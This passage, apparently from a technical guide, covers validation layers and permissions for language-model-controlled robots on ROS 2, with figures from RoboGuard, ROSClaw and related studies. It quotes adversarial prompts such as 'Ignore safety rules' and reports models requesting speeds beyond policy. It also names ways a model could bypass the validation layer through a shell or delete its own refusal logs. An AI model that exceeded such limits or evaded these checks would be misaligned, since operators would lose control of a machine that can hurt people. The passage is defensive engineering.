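For the invented robot, three simple rules cover much of the problem. The limits here are examples:

- Distance budget: the distances of all commands in a mission, ignoring their signs, add up to at most 3 m.
- Rate limit: the robot accepts at most six commands in any 60 seconds.
- Permitted area: the robot stays between 0.5 m behind its starting point and 2 m ahead of it.

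The table shows when each rule, used alone, would first refuse a command.

| Commands | Budget | Rate limit | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m forward, twenty times | The fourth | The seventh | The third |
| 1 m forward and 1 m back, in turn | The fourth | The seventh | Never |
| 5 cm forward and 5 cm back, in turn | The 61st | The seventh | Never |

If the staircase begins 2.5 m ahead, only the area rule protects the robot, because the budget allows the third metre. But the area rule depends on the robot's estimate of its position, which is wrong if someone picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere. The budget does not depend on position. The rate limit is the weakest of the three over time, since six commands a minute still allow 360 m an hour, but it gives people longer to notice that something is wrong.

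The distance budget has to count backward movement as positive too. Otherwise a metre forward and a metre back would cancel out, and the robot could move back and forth indefinitely. The validation layer should also subtract a command's distance from the budget before dispatching the command. If it waits until the movement ends, two commands that arrive together can both pass because each is checked against the same remaining distance.

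A budget can also strand the robot. With a 3 m budget, a robot that has moved 2 m forward has only 1 m left and cannot return to its starting point. The layer could reserve the return journey by accepting an outward movement only if the budget left afterwards covers the way back, which would limit the robot to 1.5 m from its starting point. A budget per mission does not limit total movement if the model can start new missions, so the model must not have the signing key.

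Hossain and colleagues used software agents doing office tasks, such as email and procurement, to test a gate that keeps a record of earlier steps. The gate tracked which files were derived from which others and compared each consequential action with the user's original restriction. They ran each of two small models 120 times under attack. The gate cut runs with forbidden effects from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Completed legitimate tasks, also out of 120, fell from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106.

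The monitor caught most cumulative failures because it kept a record of accumulated state. The full monitor caught 69 of 80 such cases, but only 16 after Hossain and colleagues removed that record. Besides "allowed" and "violation", the monitor can return "unknown" when its records are incomplete. Blocking unknown cases is the cautious choice, but it reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7% when they withheld part of the records. A robot whose position sensor often drops out would similarly complete fewer legitimate tasks.

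### Rules about order

Budgets count, but some restrictions concern the order of events. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. In its linear form, G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step", U "until" and ! "not". This rule requires that the invented robot does not drive until a person has confirmed the task:

!drive U confirm

Consider the sequence `drive`, `confirm`, `drive`. A program evaluates the rule one event at a time:

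1. The program starts in a state called "waiting".
2. The first event is `drive`. No confirmation has arrived, so the program moves to "violated" and stays there.
3. The remaining events cannot repair the violation, and the sequence fails.

The sequence `confirm`, `drive`, `drive` passes because the first event moves the program to "satisfied". Checking each command separately could not distinguish the two sequences, since `drive` is a valid command in both. Rule writers can also make mistakes with the notation. The standard U requires the confirmation to eventually arrive, so a sequence in which nobody confirms and the robot never moves also fails. The "weak until" variant accepts that sequence.

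Researchers applied such rules to robots long before language models. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) applied them to robots run by language models. However, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) says that methods of this kind typically need a person to list the constraints by hand. That becomes impractical for a robot that keeps discovering new rooms and objects.

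Ravichandran and colleagues' system, RoboGuard, has a language model write the rules instead. A designer supplies general instructions in ordinary language. In the experiments there were three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A second language model, separate from the one that plans, reads these instructions, a description of the robot's commands and the current map. It reasons step by step and writes temporal logic rules for that map. If region 1 is a building site, for example, it might write:

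G(!goto(region_1))

This means the robot never goes to region 1. Ordinary software then converts the rules into a state machine like the one for `!drive U confirm` and feeds it the planned actions in order. If the plan ends in an acceptable state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, the software discards the plan and keeps only what the safety rules allow.

The second model doesn't receive the user's request, so a manipulative request can't influence the rules directly. It writes new rules as the map changes. In one trial on a real robot, the map contained no people when a user told the robot to collide with a person. RoboGuard let the robot explore and, once it had found someone, added a rule against driving to that place.

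Ravichandran and colleagues tested 70 harmful requests in three simulated environments. Under the strongest attack they had prepared in advance, the unprotected planner produced harmful plans in 92.3% of trials, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. When the attacker could also inspect RoboGuard's internal rules and map, the rate was 5.2%. The robot still completed all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the attack succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it.

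The paper also proves that a plan which passes the check always obeys the generated rules. This proof covers only the checking step, which was already the most dependable part of the system. The remaining failures therefore came from rules that the second model got wrong or left out, for instance when it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In another test, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the second model reasoned before writing the rules and 12.8% when it did not.

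RoboGuard did far worse in Obi and colleagues' comparison, where it authorised 39 of 100 unsafe tasks. One possible reason is that the harmful requests in RoboGuard's own evaluation, such as following someone secretly or entering a closed area, closely match its three instructions. The second model can more easily miss a hazard that no instruction mentions.

RoboGuard would also let the hospital robot go to Station 103. The second model doesn't receive the operator's request for Station 101, so it can't detect that the destination is wrong. RoboGuard withholds the request to protect that model from malicious users, but an authorisation check needs the request, so the robot would still need something like a signed mission.

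### Checking a whole program before dispatch

A rule that refuses the fifth command of a bad plan leaves the robot wherever the first four commands took it. The maintainer of URML, an open-source language for robot programs, makes this argument in a forum post, *Where does an intent-validation layer sit relative to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard*. The maintainer claims that URML checks an entire program before dispatch, so the robot does not begin a plan that contains a forbidden step. For example, if the permitted area extends 4 m ahead of the robot and a program contains five 1 m drives, checking each command separately would let the robot drive 4 m before stopping it, while checking the whole program would prevent it from moving at all.

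According to URML-MARS, the project's public repository, the validator checks, in order, argument types, the robot's capabilities, site limits, variable use and regulatory compliance. Site limits can include fenced-off areas and zones with people in them. Version 0.1.0 dates from May 2026 and has a single maintainer. The project reports successful runs on a software stand-in and a simulated wheeled robot, and does not claim to have validated the system on hardware.

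Checking a whole program only helps when the agent submits one. An agent that looks at a new camera image after every movement sends one command at a time, so a whole-program check treats twenty drives as twenty separate programs. Such an agent needs the budget and the area rule, because both take earlier commands into account.

In a reply to the post, the maintainer of a tool for testing attacks on simulated robots argued that evaluating a layer that checks intentions requires observing the resulting motion. A validator's own tests can show that it refuses the programs it should, but not that the programs it accepts move the robot as expected.

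### Who writes the policy

A signature shows who approved a mission, but it does not limit the mission's scope. An operator who is tired of signing updates might sign a single mission that covers every station on the floor. The planted notice would then succeed even though every cryptographic check passes.

Errors can also enter when software turns the request into a mission. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, a language model may propose the mission's fields, deterministic code then checks them, and the operator confirms them. If someone says "bring the package to the office" and the building has two offices, the model may pick one without asking. The mission is well formed and its destination is valid, so only the operator can notice if it is the wrong office. The confirmation screen should therefore prominently show the interpreted destination, along with any permission that affects safety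 or privacy, such as recording video.

The model that proposes the mission should receive only the operator's words and a trusted list of places. If it also receives camera images, a notice planted in the camera's view can change the mission before anyone has signed it.

Writing rules that express what people want is difficult, but checking commands against them takes little time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translated customer service rules for an airline and a shop into a logic language and enforced them outside the model. With 32 software agents running at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds on the server.

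Letting users write the rules does not necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of the excess actions. Those who first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked 40%.

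The rules rarely decided whether an action went ahead. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". A person approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead under these rules. The study compared complete designs and recruited some of the rule-writing group later, so it does not show why those participants approved more. It does show that a policy can appear to set limits while leaving nearly every decision to a later prompt.

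### When to ask a person

Human approval works better when the person can see what the action would achieve. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from a software agent, half of which broke the user's stated restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
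|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing the restriction and the history at all. Arranging them may have helped further, but the interval around the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden requests, and they knew they were in a study. In ordinary use, forbidden requests would be much rarer and reviewers would probably pay less attention.

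For the invented robot, "Allow `drive(1.0, 0.30)`?" is the weakest kind of prompt. A more useful one would read: "You asked the robot to move a little closer to the table. It has already moved 2 m. This command would take it 1 m further, past the table."

Frequent prompts make users less attentive. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the software approved actions automatically, sometimes because the user had switched off prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

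Approving each command separately is a bigger problem with a robot, because it has to stand still while it waits. If a hypothetical robot covers half a metre in ten steps and each approval takes 33 seconds, a person needs five and a half minutes to approve five seconds of driving. If the person instead approves one mission of up to 0.5 m, they decide only once, and a distance budget enforces the limit. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes comparable methods for software agents, including approving whole plans and automatically approving actions inside a restricted environment. Anthropic reports that the restricted environment reduced approval prompts in its coding agent by 84%.

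*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives a workable order for such decisions. Fixed rules first refuse actions that are never acceptable, other rules then allow low-risk actions, and a person decides the rest. An action's category depends on whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it could do. AuthGuard-R similarly varies the number of approvals required. One person's approval may be enough for a public corridor, while a restricted area may need approval from both an operator and a supervisor.

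People can also help when the software lacks evidence. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending "unknown" results to a reviewer with a note of what is missing. If the hypothetical robot's position sensor stops working, a person nearby can see whether the robot is still inside the permitted area.

An approval should cover only the exact command that the person reviewed. Any change to the arguments, such as increasing a drive distance from 0.3 m to 0.8 m, has to cancel the approval. The validation layer also has to check the surroundings again after the approval, because a careful decision can take half a minute and the surroundings may change in that time.

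## Validation before a ROS 2 topic or action

Once the validation layer has accepted the call for 0.3 m at 0.15 m/s, it can pass the command to ROS 2 either as a stream of velocity messages on a topic or as a single goal sent to an action. Each velocity message contains only part of the command, but a goal contains all of it, so the program that receives the goal can still refuse the command.

### Velocity messages and action goals

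The tool server is the program that receives the model's tool calls. To drive the invented robot 0.3 m using a topic, it publishes a Twist of 0.15 m/s every 50 milliseconds for two seconds and then a Twist of zero. Topics are one-way, as Biggs and colleagues note, so the tool server gets no reply and has to use the robot's odometry to determine when to stop. A downstream program can reject a 1.5 m/s message, but it can't determine whether a 0.15 m/s message belongs to a drive of 0.3 m or of 20 m.

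With an action, the tool server sends the distance and speed together as a goal. The action server, the program on the robot that carries out the goal, can check both values before the robot moves and accept or refuse the goal. If it accepts, it produces the velocity messages itself. One drawback is that an action server normally continues with a goal even if the program that sent it crashes, whereas a robot that needs a steady stream of velocity messages stops when they stop arriving.

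*A Standard Interface from LLM to Robot Actions*, a proposal on the ROS community's forum, maps a `navigate_to` command to a velocity topic. The conversion discards the destination, so programs downstream can't check whether the robot is allowed to go there. The proposal leaves open whether `move_arm` should be a ROS 2 action instead of a topic. An action is the better choice for both commands when they come from a language model.

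### The life of a goal

Suppose the invented robot offers `drive` as a ROS 2 action. Underneath, according to Biggs and colleagues, an action consists of three services and two topics, and a goal passes through these steps:

1. Request: the client generates a unique identifier for the goal and sends it with the distance and speed.
2. Acceptance or refusal: the action server runs its goal callback, a function that returns "accept" or "reject". A rejected goal ends here.
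3. Execution: the server moves the robot and publishes feedback, such as the distance covered so far. The developer decides how often.
4. Cancellation, if a client requests it: another callback accepts or rejects the request.
5. Result: the goal ends as succeeded, aborted by the server or cancelled, and the client fetches the result.

The goal callback is the natural place to check a goal, but the developer has to write the check. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *rclpy.action.server module*, the default callbacks in the Python library accept every goal and reject every cancellation. If a developer writes only the motion code, the resulting `drive` action will accept a goal of 50 m at 1.5 m/s and reject any request to cancel it.

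The example server in the ROS 2 documentation's *Writing an action server and client (C++)*, which computes a sequence of numbers, also accepts all goals. It accepts cancellations too, but the code that computes the sequence checks for them only once a second. With a `drive` action copied from this example, a robot moving at the schema's top speed could travel another 0.30 m after a cancellation request before it started braking, and 0.09 m more while braking. A similar official example by Perron and Zhang uses its goal callback to reject requests for sequences longer than 46, because the numbers would become too large for the program to store. A range check for `drive` belongs in the same callback.

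### The same check in two programs

On the invented robot, both the tool server and the action server check the command. In shortened form:

```python
# Tool server: receives the model's calls
def drive(distance_m, speed_mps):
    if not in_range(distance_m, speed_mps):
        return "Refused: allowed -1.0 to 1.0 m, 0.05 to 0.30 m/s"
    if not mission_allows("drive", distance_m):
        return "Refused: outside the signed mission"
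    return send_goal(distance_m, speed_mps, seen_version)

# Action server: receives goals from every client
def goal_callback(goal):
    if not in_range(goal.distance_m, goal.speed_mps):
        return REJECT
    if paused or moving or goal.version != state_version:
        return REJECT
    if not path_clear(goal.distance_m):
        return REJECT
    moving = True
    return ACCEPT
```

The tool server's check gives the model a usable reason for a refusal. ROS 2's standard response to a goal request indicates whether the action server accepted the goal, but it has no field for a reason. If only the action server checked commands, the model would receive a refusal without an explanation.

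The action server's check covers goals that never went through the tool server. An action can have several clients, and on the invented robot these might include a remote-control app, a scheduling program and a test script left running by mistake. The check also catches invalid goals caused by a bug in the tool server, unless the action server has the same bug. Sharing one `in_range` function keeps the limits identical but makes a shared bug more likely, so a cautious developer might write the action server's function separately and test that the two agree.

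The distance budget should also be in the action server, or in a program it queries, because only the action server receives every goal. If a test script drives the robot 2 m, a budget kept in the tool server won't include that distance.

The callback sets `moving` when it accepts a goal, rather than when the wheels start, so that it rejects a second goal arriving in between. The server has to clear `moving` whether the goal succeeds, aborts or is cancelled, or the callback will reject every later goal. According to the ROS 2 documentation, callbacks need to return quickly, so `path_clear` should use the most recent scan already in memory, with a limit on its age, instead of waiting for the next one.

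### Commands that arrive too late

The tool server gets the robot's state only from messages, which are always slightly old. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of this delay in a factory. In its example, a language-model planner issues a command to restart a conveyor. While the command waits for confirmation, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still well formed when it arrives, but it no longer suits the state of the line.

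In their tests, a check against a copy of the state always left a gap: it could miss a pause that came anywhere from a few milliseconds to more than 100 milliseconds after the command. The gap closed only when the controller that held the state checked it in the same cycle as it acted on the command. On the invented robot, the action server should therefore hold the `paused` flag. This works only for facts that a program holds itself. A person can still step into the path just after `path_clear` returns true.

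A pause that has ended can also cause trouble. Suppose someone pauses the robot, puts a chair in front of it and resumes it. A command from before the pause then arrives and finds the robot unpaused. The variable `state_version` prevents this. It goes up by one at every pause and every resume, so a command that the tool server prepared at version 7 arrives at version 9 and the action server rejects it. (In this example the lidar would probably detect the chair, but it would not detect that the operator had changed the plan.)

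In D'Agati and colleagues' tests, only commands with such a version number were refused after a pause had started and ended. The developer has to choose carefully what changes the number. When any update in the system changed it, unrelated updates caused up to 100% of valid commands to be refused. A version number that also increased with each battery reading would make the invented robot nearly useless. D'Agati and colleagues tested prototypes with software controllers and say their results do not certify safety.

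### Checks in front of an existing action server

Many robots use action servers that their developers did not write, such as Nav2 for navigation and MoveIt 2 for planning arm movements. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, put a monitor between the clients and such a server, so that nobody has to modify the server. The monitor sends each message to a separate program that checks it against formal rules, and forwards it if it passes. What the monitor can still do after a violation depends on how far the goal has got:

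| Message that breaks a rule | Monitor's response | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal request | Replies "not accepted" without contacting the server | Does not start |
| Server's acceptance | Requests cancellation and tells the client "not accepted" | May have started, stops if the server cancels |
| Feedback or status | Requests cancellation and withholds the message | Stops if the server cancels |
| Request for the result | Replies "status unknown" | Carries on |
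| Result | Replies "aborted" | Has already finished |
| Cancellation request | Replies "rejected" | Carries on |

Only refusing the goal request reliably prevents movement. The next two responses depend on the server accepting cancellations, and a Python server with the default callbacks rejects them. These responses can also mislead the client. If the monitor cancels a goal just after the server has accepted it, the client receives "not accepted" even though the robot may have moved a few centimetres, so the tool server should read the odometry before it reports to the model that the robot did not move. The last row is easy to get wrong when writing rules, because a rule that blocks a cancellation keeps the robot moving.

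Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the monitor on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. Nav2 controlled the driving and MoveIt 2 controlled the arm, but neither received information about what the other was doing. The monitor's rules allowed a drive to start only with the arm folded or in a carrying position, and blocked new arm movements and gripper openings during a drive. Without the monitor, the robot dropped a box when a program sent a command to open the gripper 2 m into a 5 m drive. With the monitor, the gripper stayed closed and the robot kept driving.

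The trials did not test that refusal because none included an attempt to start a drive with the arm extended. The rules, as written, also seem to leave a gap. If the arm starts unfolding a fraction of a second before a drive, it is still nearly folded when the monitor checks it, so the monitor allows the drive. The arm then keeps unfolding because the rules refuse only new arm movements.

The checking adds little delay to a physical movement. With one client and one server, it added roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds per goal at the shorter message lengths. With the longest messages, the median delay across all set-ups was 16.8 milliseconds, which is under 1% of a two-second drive. The benchmark's goals finished almost at once, so the monitor made a typical run 6.5 times slower. The benchmark's checking program approved everything, and real rules could take longer.

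The monitor receives traffic only from programs that the developer has rerouted through it. A client missing from the configuration can still contact the server directly.

### ROSClaw's contract

Cardenas and colleagues built the most fully documented validation layer of this kind for language models. ROSClaw, from March 2026, connects OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that works with many models, to ROS 2. They describe the layer as a contract with four parts:

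- a list of tools with typed arguments
- software that puts sensor readings into a standard form for the model
- a validator
- a log

At each step, the model receives an observation and requests a tool. The validator returns "allow" or "block" with a reason. If it allows the request, the request goes to ROS 2. If it blocks the request, the model receives the reason and can try something else. This contract stays the same when the developer replaces the model, so differences in behaviour come mainly from the models. A separate emergency stop halts the robot regardless of what the model does.

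The eight tools publish to a topic, read from a topic, call a service, send an action goal, read a parameter, set a parameter, list the topics and fetch a camera image. On their own, they would give the model the same wide access as any generic ROS 2 interface, but an allowlist restricts it. On a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, the model could publish only to `/cmd_vel` and send goals only to Nav2's `/navigate_to_pose`. The validator blocked velocity messages above 1.0 m/s or 1.5 rad/s.

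To see how often models would exceed the policy, Cardenas and colleagues wrote ten adversarial prompts, such as "Ignore safety rules" and "Maximum speed, no limits". They gave each prompt ten times to each of four models, for 100 trials per model.

| Model | Trials with a blocked request | Blocked requests per trial | Median excess speed requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 0.18 | 1.22 times the limit |
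| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 0.32 | 1.28 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 0.78 | 1.44 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 1.21 | 1.57 times |

None of the blocked requests reached the robot. This is weaker evidence for the validator than it sounds, because the scoring counted a trial as an attempt to break the policy only if the validator blocked something. A forbidden request that the validator let through would not have counted. The trials do show how often the validator had to block each model's requests. The gap between the two best models could be due to chance, and Cardenas and colleagues present the ranking as an illustration because all four models date from early 2026.

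The speed limit was also generous. ROBOTIS, the manufacturer, lists a top speed of 0.26 m/s for the TurtleBot3 Waffle Pi used in the trials, so the robot could not have driven at 1.0 m/s. The results therefore show which requests the software stopped, but not whether any of them would have caused a collision.

In smaller trials with 50 prompts per model, the order of the models stayed the same on a four-legged robot and a humanoid, but the shares rose to 12 to 48% on the four-legged robot and 14 to 54% on the humanoid. Cardenas and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger number of interfaces, which gave the models more ways to request something forbidden. An allowlist written for a wheeled robot therefore needs another review before use on a robot with arms.

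### The comparison with ROSA

Cardenas and colleagues also compared ROSClaw with ROSA, a ROS agent from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Both used GPT-5.2 on the same robot, with the same tasks, allowlist and speed limits. The validator enforced the limits in every run, and in half of the runs the text given to the model also included them.

| Framework | Model told the limits | Ordinary tasks completed | Adversarial trials with a blocked request |
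|---|---|---|---|
| ROSClaw | Yes | 84.0% | 9% |
| ROSClaw | No | 82.5% | 12% |
| ROSA | Yes | 75.5% | 14% |
| ROSA | No | 73.0% | 22% |

Telling the model the limits takes almost no effort and reduced blocked requests in both frameworks, although with 100 adversarial trials in each row, neither reduction is large enough to rule out chance. Enforcement is still needed, because the model exceeded limits it had been told in 9% and 14% of trials.

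ROSClaw completed more ordinary tasks even when both frameworks showed the limits. Cardenas and colleagues credit its descriptions of the robot's interfaces, its tool definitions and the explanations it returns after a refusal. The experiment did not vary these separately, so we can't tell which helped. The comparison also comes from ROSClaw's developers.

### What went wrong below the safety limits

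Most failures on ordinary tasks were unrelated to speed limits. Malformed arguments, such as text in place of a velocity, accounted for 38% of Llama 4's failures and 8% of Claude's. A schema check catches these arguments before they reach ROS 2.

In another 26% of failures, a model chose the wrong kind of interface, for example by publishing to a topic when the robot expected an action goal. On the humanoid, Llama 4 made this mistake in 41% of its failed trials. The mistake is easy to miss because publishing to a topic succeeds even if no program is listening, so the model may treat the command as completed. If a model sends a goal to an action that does not exist, the goal is never accepted, and the tool server can report this as an error. A narrow tool such as `drive` prevents the mistake because the developer has already chosen the interface.

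Models also repeated blocked commands without changing them. These loops made up 19% of all failures, 4% for Claude and 31% for Llama 4. ROSClaw had no limit on retries at the time, though its developers planned one. The immediate harm is that the robot stays still while the model keeps using computing time. A loop is more serious if the robot has stopped somewhere inconvenient, such as a doorway.

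### Where the speed guarantee ends

ROSClaw guarantees that no velocity message it publishes exceeds the limits, but this guarantee does not cover navigation goals. The validator can check that the model is allowed to use Nav2 and record the request, but it cannot check speed because a `/navigate_to_pose` goal contains a destination and no speed. Nav2 then plans the route and produces its own velocity messages, which do not pass through ROSClaw.

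Suppose the developer of the invented robot adds navigation and leaves Nav2's maximum speed at 1.5 m/s. The validator would reject a `drive` command at 0.31 m/s, but a permitted navigation goal could move the robot at nearly five times that speed. The developer has to set Nav2's own maximum to 0.30 m/s and prevent the model from changing it. A limiter between Nav2 and the wheels would cap the speed for both `drive` commands and navigation goals, and belongs with the limits that act during motion.

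For direct commands, the velocity limit does not restrict how far the robot travels or keep it away from obstacles. ROSClaw offers an optional check that blocks forward motion when the lidar measures an obstacle within 0.35 m. Otherwise, Cardenas and colleagues leave collision avoidance and workspace limits to other software.

### Finding an interface and being allowed to use it

ROS 2 programs can look up which topics, services and actions currently exist. ROSClaw uses this to write a list of the robot's interfaces into the model's prompt, which is why moving it to a new robot took only 10 to 15 minutes. Its developers use the list only to inform the model and set permissions in the separate allowlist. If a technician starts a motor calibration program, its service appears in the list, but the model still can't call it.

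*ros2_lingua*, an open-source project by the developer Purahan, relies more heavily on such a list. Each program on the robot registers its capabilities, giving each one's name, description, parameters and the ROS 2 action or service to call. The model receives only this live registry, and the software checks the model's output against it before dispatch. A fixed list in a prompt, by contrast, goes out of date as soon as a program crashes, and the model then outputs a call to a capability that is no longer available. In a second post, *Ros2_lingua*, Purahan adds that each entry can state preconditions, so that a planner can insert a missing step, such as stabilising a humanoid before it walks.

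A registry alone confuses presence with permission, however. If every registered command is open to the model, then whoever writes a program for the robot also decides what the model may do, perhaps without realising it. The calibration program would become available by registering itself. The safer rule is to offer the model only commands that are both registered now and on an allowlist that a person wrote:

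| | On the allowlist | Not on the allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Running now | `drive`: offered | Motor calibration: hidden and refused |
| Not running | `go_to` after a crash: refused, with the reason | Refused |

A running program may also be temporarily unable to act. Another developer asked Purahan what happens when a robot's own safety system latches, stopping the robot and blocking movement until someone resets it. Purahan replied that the registry does not react, because the program offering the movement is still running. The robot rejects the goal, and ros2_lingua, which could loop before a recent change, now retries a limited number of times and then gives up.

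Purahan proposes that the safety system publish a fact such as `safety_ok`, which every movement would require as a precondition. This is better than removing the command from the registry because the model receives "blocked by safety latch" instead of "capability not found". After a "capability not found" message, the model might try another way to move the robot.

Purahan was also changing the software to report failure when an action server is unavailable. It had been reporting success, a leftover from a demonstration mode. The project has one contributor and had not run on real hardware, only in a mock set-up, so these lessons come only from its design.

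### Making the validation layer unavoidable

All of these checks work only if the model's requests have to go through them, and a default ROS 2 installation doesn't enforce this. Any program that can join the robot's network can publish to `cmd_vel` or send a goal to `drive`. A model with a terminal on that network can do the same with the standard ROS 2 command-line tools. *OpenRUA* (2026) describes an agent that operates robots with these tools, which can list the interfaces, publish messages, call services and send action goals. This access is convenient for research on capable agents, but it also lets a model bypass a robot's validation layer.

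The agent's software should run on a different machine or in an isolated environment, with no shell that reaches the robot's network. It should connect only to the tool server. If the model needs a shell for other work, such as analysing data, the shell can run in a separate environment with no route to the robot.

A gateway can enforce part of this separation. *ROS2 Connect* (2026) describes a server that connects remote programs to a robot. The server handles only authentication messages until the client has proved its identity, then forwards data only for the topics, services and actions that the developer has listed. The list controls which interfaces a client can reach, so if it includes `cmd_vel`, another program behind the gateway must still check the speed.

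### Permissions in SROS 2

SROS 2, the security extension of ROS 2, enforces permissions inside the robot's network. A program proves its identity with a certificate and a private key, and a signed file lists what the program may do. *ROS 2 Access Control Policies* (White and Fazzari, 2019) states that a policy denies everything it does not explicitly allow. Publishing to a topic and subscribing to it require separate permissions, as do calling an action and executing it. If one rule allows something and another denies it, the denial takes precedence.

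For the invented robot, the permissions might look like this:

| Program | `drive` action | `cmd_vel` topic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's software | None | None |
| Tool server | Call | None |
| Action server | Execute | Publish |
| Wheel driver | None | Subscribe |

In the policy file, the tool server's part would be:

```xml
<profile ns="/" node="tool_server">
  <actions call="ALLOW">
    <action>drive</action>
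  </actions>
  <topics subscribe="ALLOW">
    <topic>scan</topic>
  </topics>
</profile>
```

A working policy needs further entries, such as those for the parameter messages that every ROS 2 program uses. With these permissions, even a faulty tool server can't publish a velocity. It can only send `drive` goals, which the action server checks again.

The tool server also must not have permission to call the service that changes the action server's parameters if the limits are stored there.

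The documentation describes several limits of this protection:

- SROS 2 controls access to interfaces, not the values in messages. A program with permission to publish to `cmd_vel` can publish 1.5 m/s.
- Security is off by default. The ROS 2 documentation's *ROS 2 Security* adds that even after someone turns it on, a program with incorrect security files still starts, but without protection, unless the developer selects the strict setting `Enforce`.
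- Programs in one process share an identity. ROS 2 developers sometimes load several components, called nodes, into one process to save time and memory. In *ROS 2 Security Enclaves*, White and Arguedas (2020) explain that each node can then use the permissions of the others. The agent's software must therefore never share a process with the tool server or the action server.
- Patterns can allow too much. A policy can use `*` to match many names at once, but White and Fazzari warn that a pattern meant for topics and services may also cover actions, and suggest discouraging such patterns.
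- A bridge that connects ROS 2 to another network acts with its own permissions. ROSClaw's trials used such a bridge, called rosbridge. If several programs can reach a bridge, SROS 2 can't give each of them different rights, so the bridge has to do so itself.
- Withdrawing a permission is harder than granting one. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, cites research from 2022 which found that a compromised program could keep its access after the withdrawal of its certificate.

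The last limit is a reason to let permissions expire soon. The example file in the ROS 2 documentation's *Setting access controls* is valid for ten years, which is fine for a tutorial but long for a robot in a hospital. However, shorter periods mean signing and distributing more files. *SROS2* (2022), which presents the security tools, acknowledges that people make mistakes when distributing them.

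A developer can check this setup by running test programs with security set to `Enforce`. A program with the tool server's credentials should be able to call `drive` but not publish to `cmd_vel`, and a program with no credentials should be able to do neither. Repeating this test after every software update would show whether the robot has silently started without its protection.

### The audit log

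ROSClaw logs the time, the observation, the model's request, the validator's decision, the reason for it and the outcome. It logs each request before the decision takes effect, so blocked requests stay on record. Cardenas and colleagues used this log to find that malformed arguments caused a much larger share of Llama 4's failures than of Claude's. An operator can also use it to notice if a new model triggers far more refusals than the one it replaced.

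The tool server's log records only what passes through it, so the action server needs its own log. ROS 2 publishes the status of only those goals that the action server has accepted. Unless the action server also records the goals it rejects, nobody can later find out that a program repeatedly sent goals of 50 m.

The goal's unique identifier connects the two logs. The tool server creates it when sending the goal, and it also appears in the feedback, status and result, so an investigator can follow one command from the model's request to the distance the robot travelled. If an accepted goal's identifier is missing from the tool server's log, another program sent that goal. On a robot that only the model is supposed to command, this is evidence that commands can bypass the validation layer.

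The tool server has to log the result of a movement promptly. A Python action server keeps the result for 10 seconds by default, so a tool server that takes longer to restart after a crash may be unable to retrieve it and should then record the outcome as unknown. The logs also have to be stored where the agent's software can't change them, since a model that can edit files might delete the record of its own refused requests while freeing disk space.

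## Limits that act while the robot is moving

A `drive` of 1 m takes 3.3 seconds at 0.30 m/s and 20 seconds at 0.05 m/s. A person can step into the path after the pre-dispatch checks finish, so a runtime monitor has to keep comparing the movement with new sensor readings.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

The reaction delay t runs from the moment an obstacle appears to the moment the robot starts braking. During this time the robot keeps its speed v and covers v·t. It then brakes at a rate b, which takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the braking distance is v²/(2b). Together:

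stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2b)

For the invented robot, with b = 0.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, this gives:

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | 0.01 m | 0.0025 m | About 0.01 m | 0.3 s |
| 0.30 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.09 m | 0.15 m | 0.8 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.30 m | 2.25 m | 2.55 m | 3.2 s |

At five times the speed, the robot needs 17 times the distance to stop, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A delay before braking also adds to the stopping distance. If the language model itself had to detect the person and took 2 seconds, the stopping distance at 0.30 m/s would rise from 0.15 to 0.69 m.

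The sensor has to detect an obstacle at least this far beyond the robot's front edge, plus a margin. At 0.30 m/s a cheap distance sensor is enough, but at 1.5 m/s the sensor must reliably detect a chair leg more than 2.55 m away. A bumper can stop the robot only after contact. Walls and doors also shorten the usable range. If only 0.5 m of floor is visible beyond a door frame, the robot should go through the doorway at no more than about 0.61 m/s.

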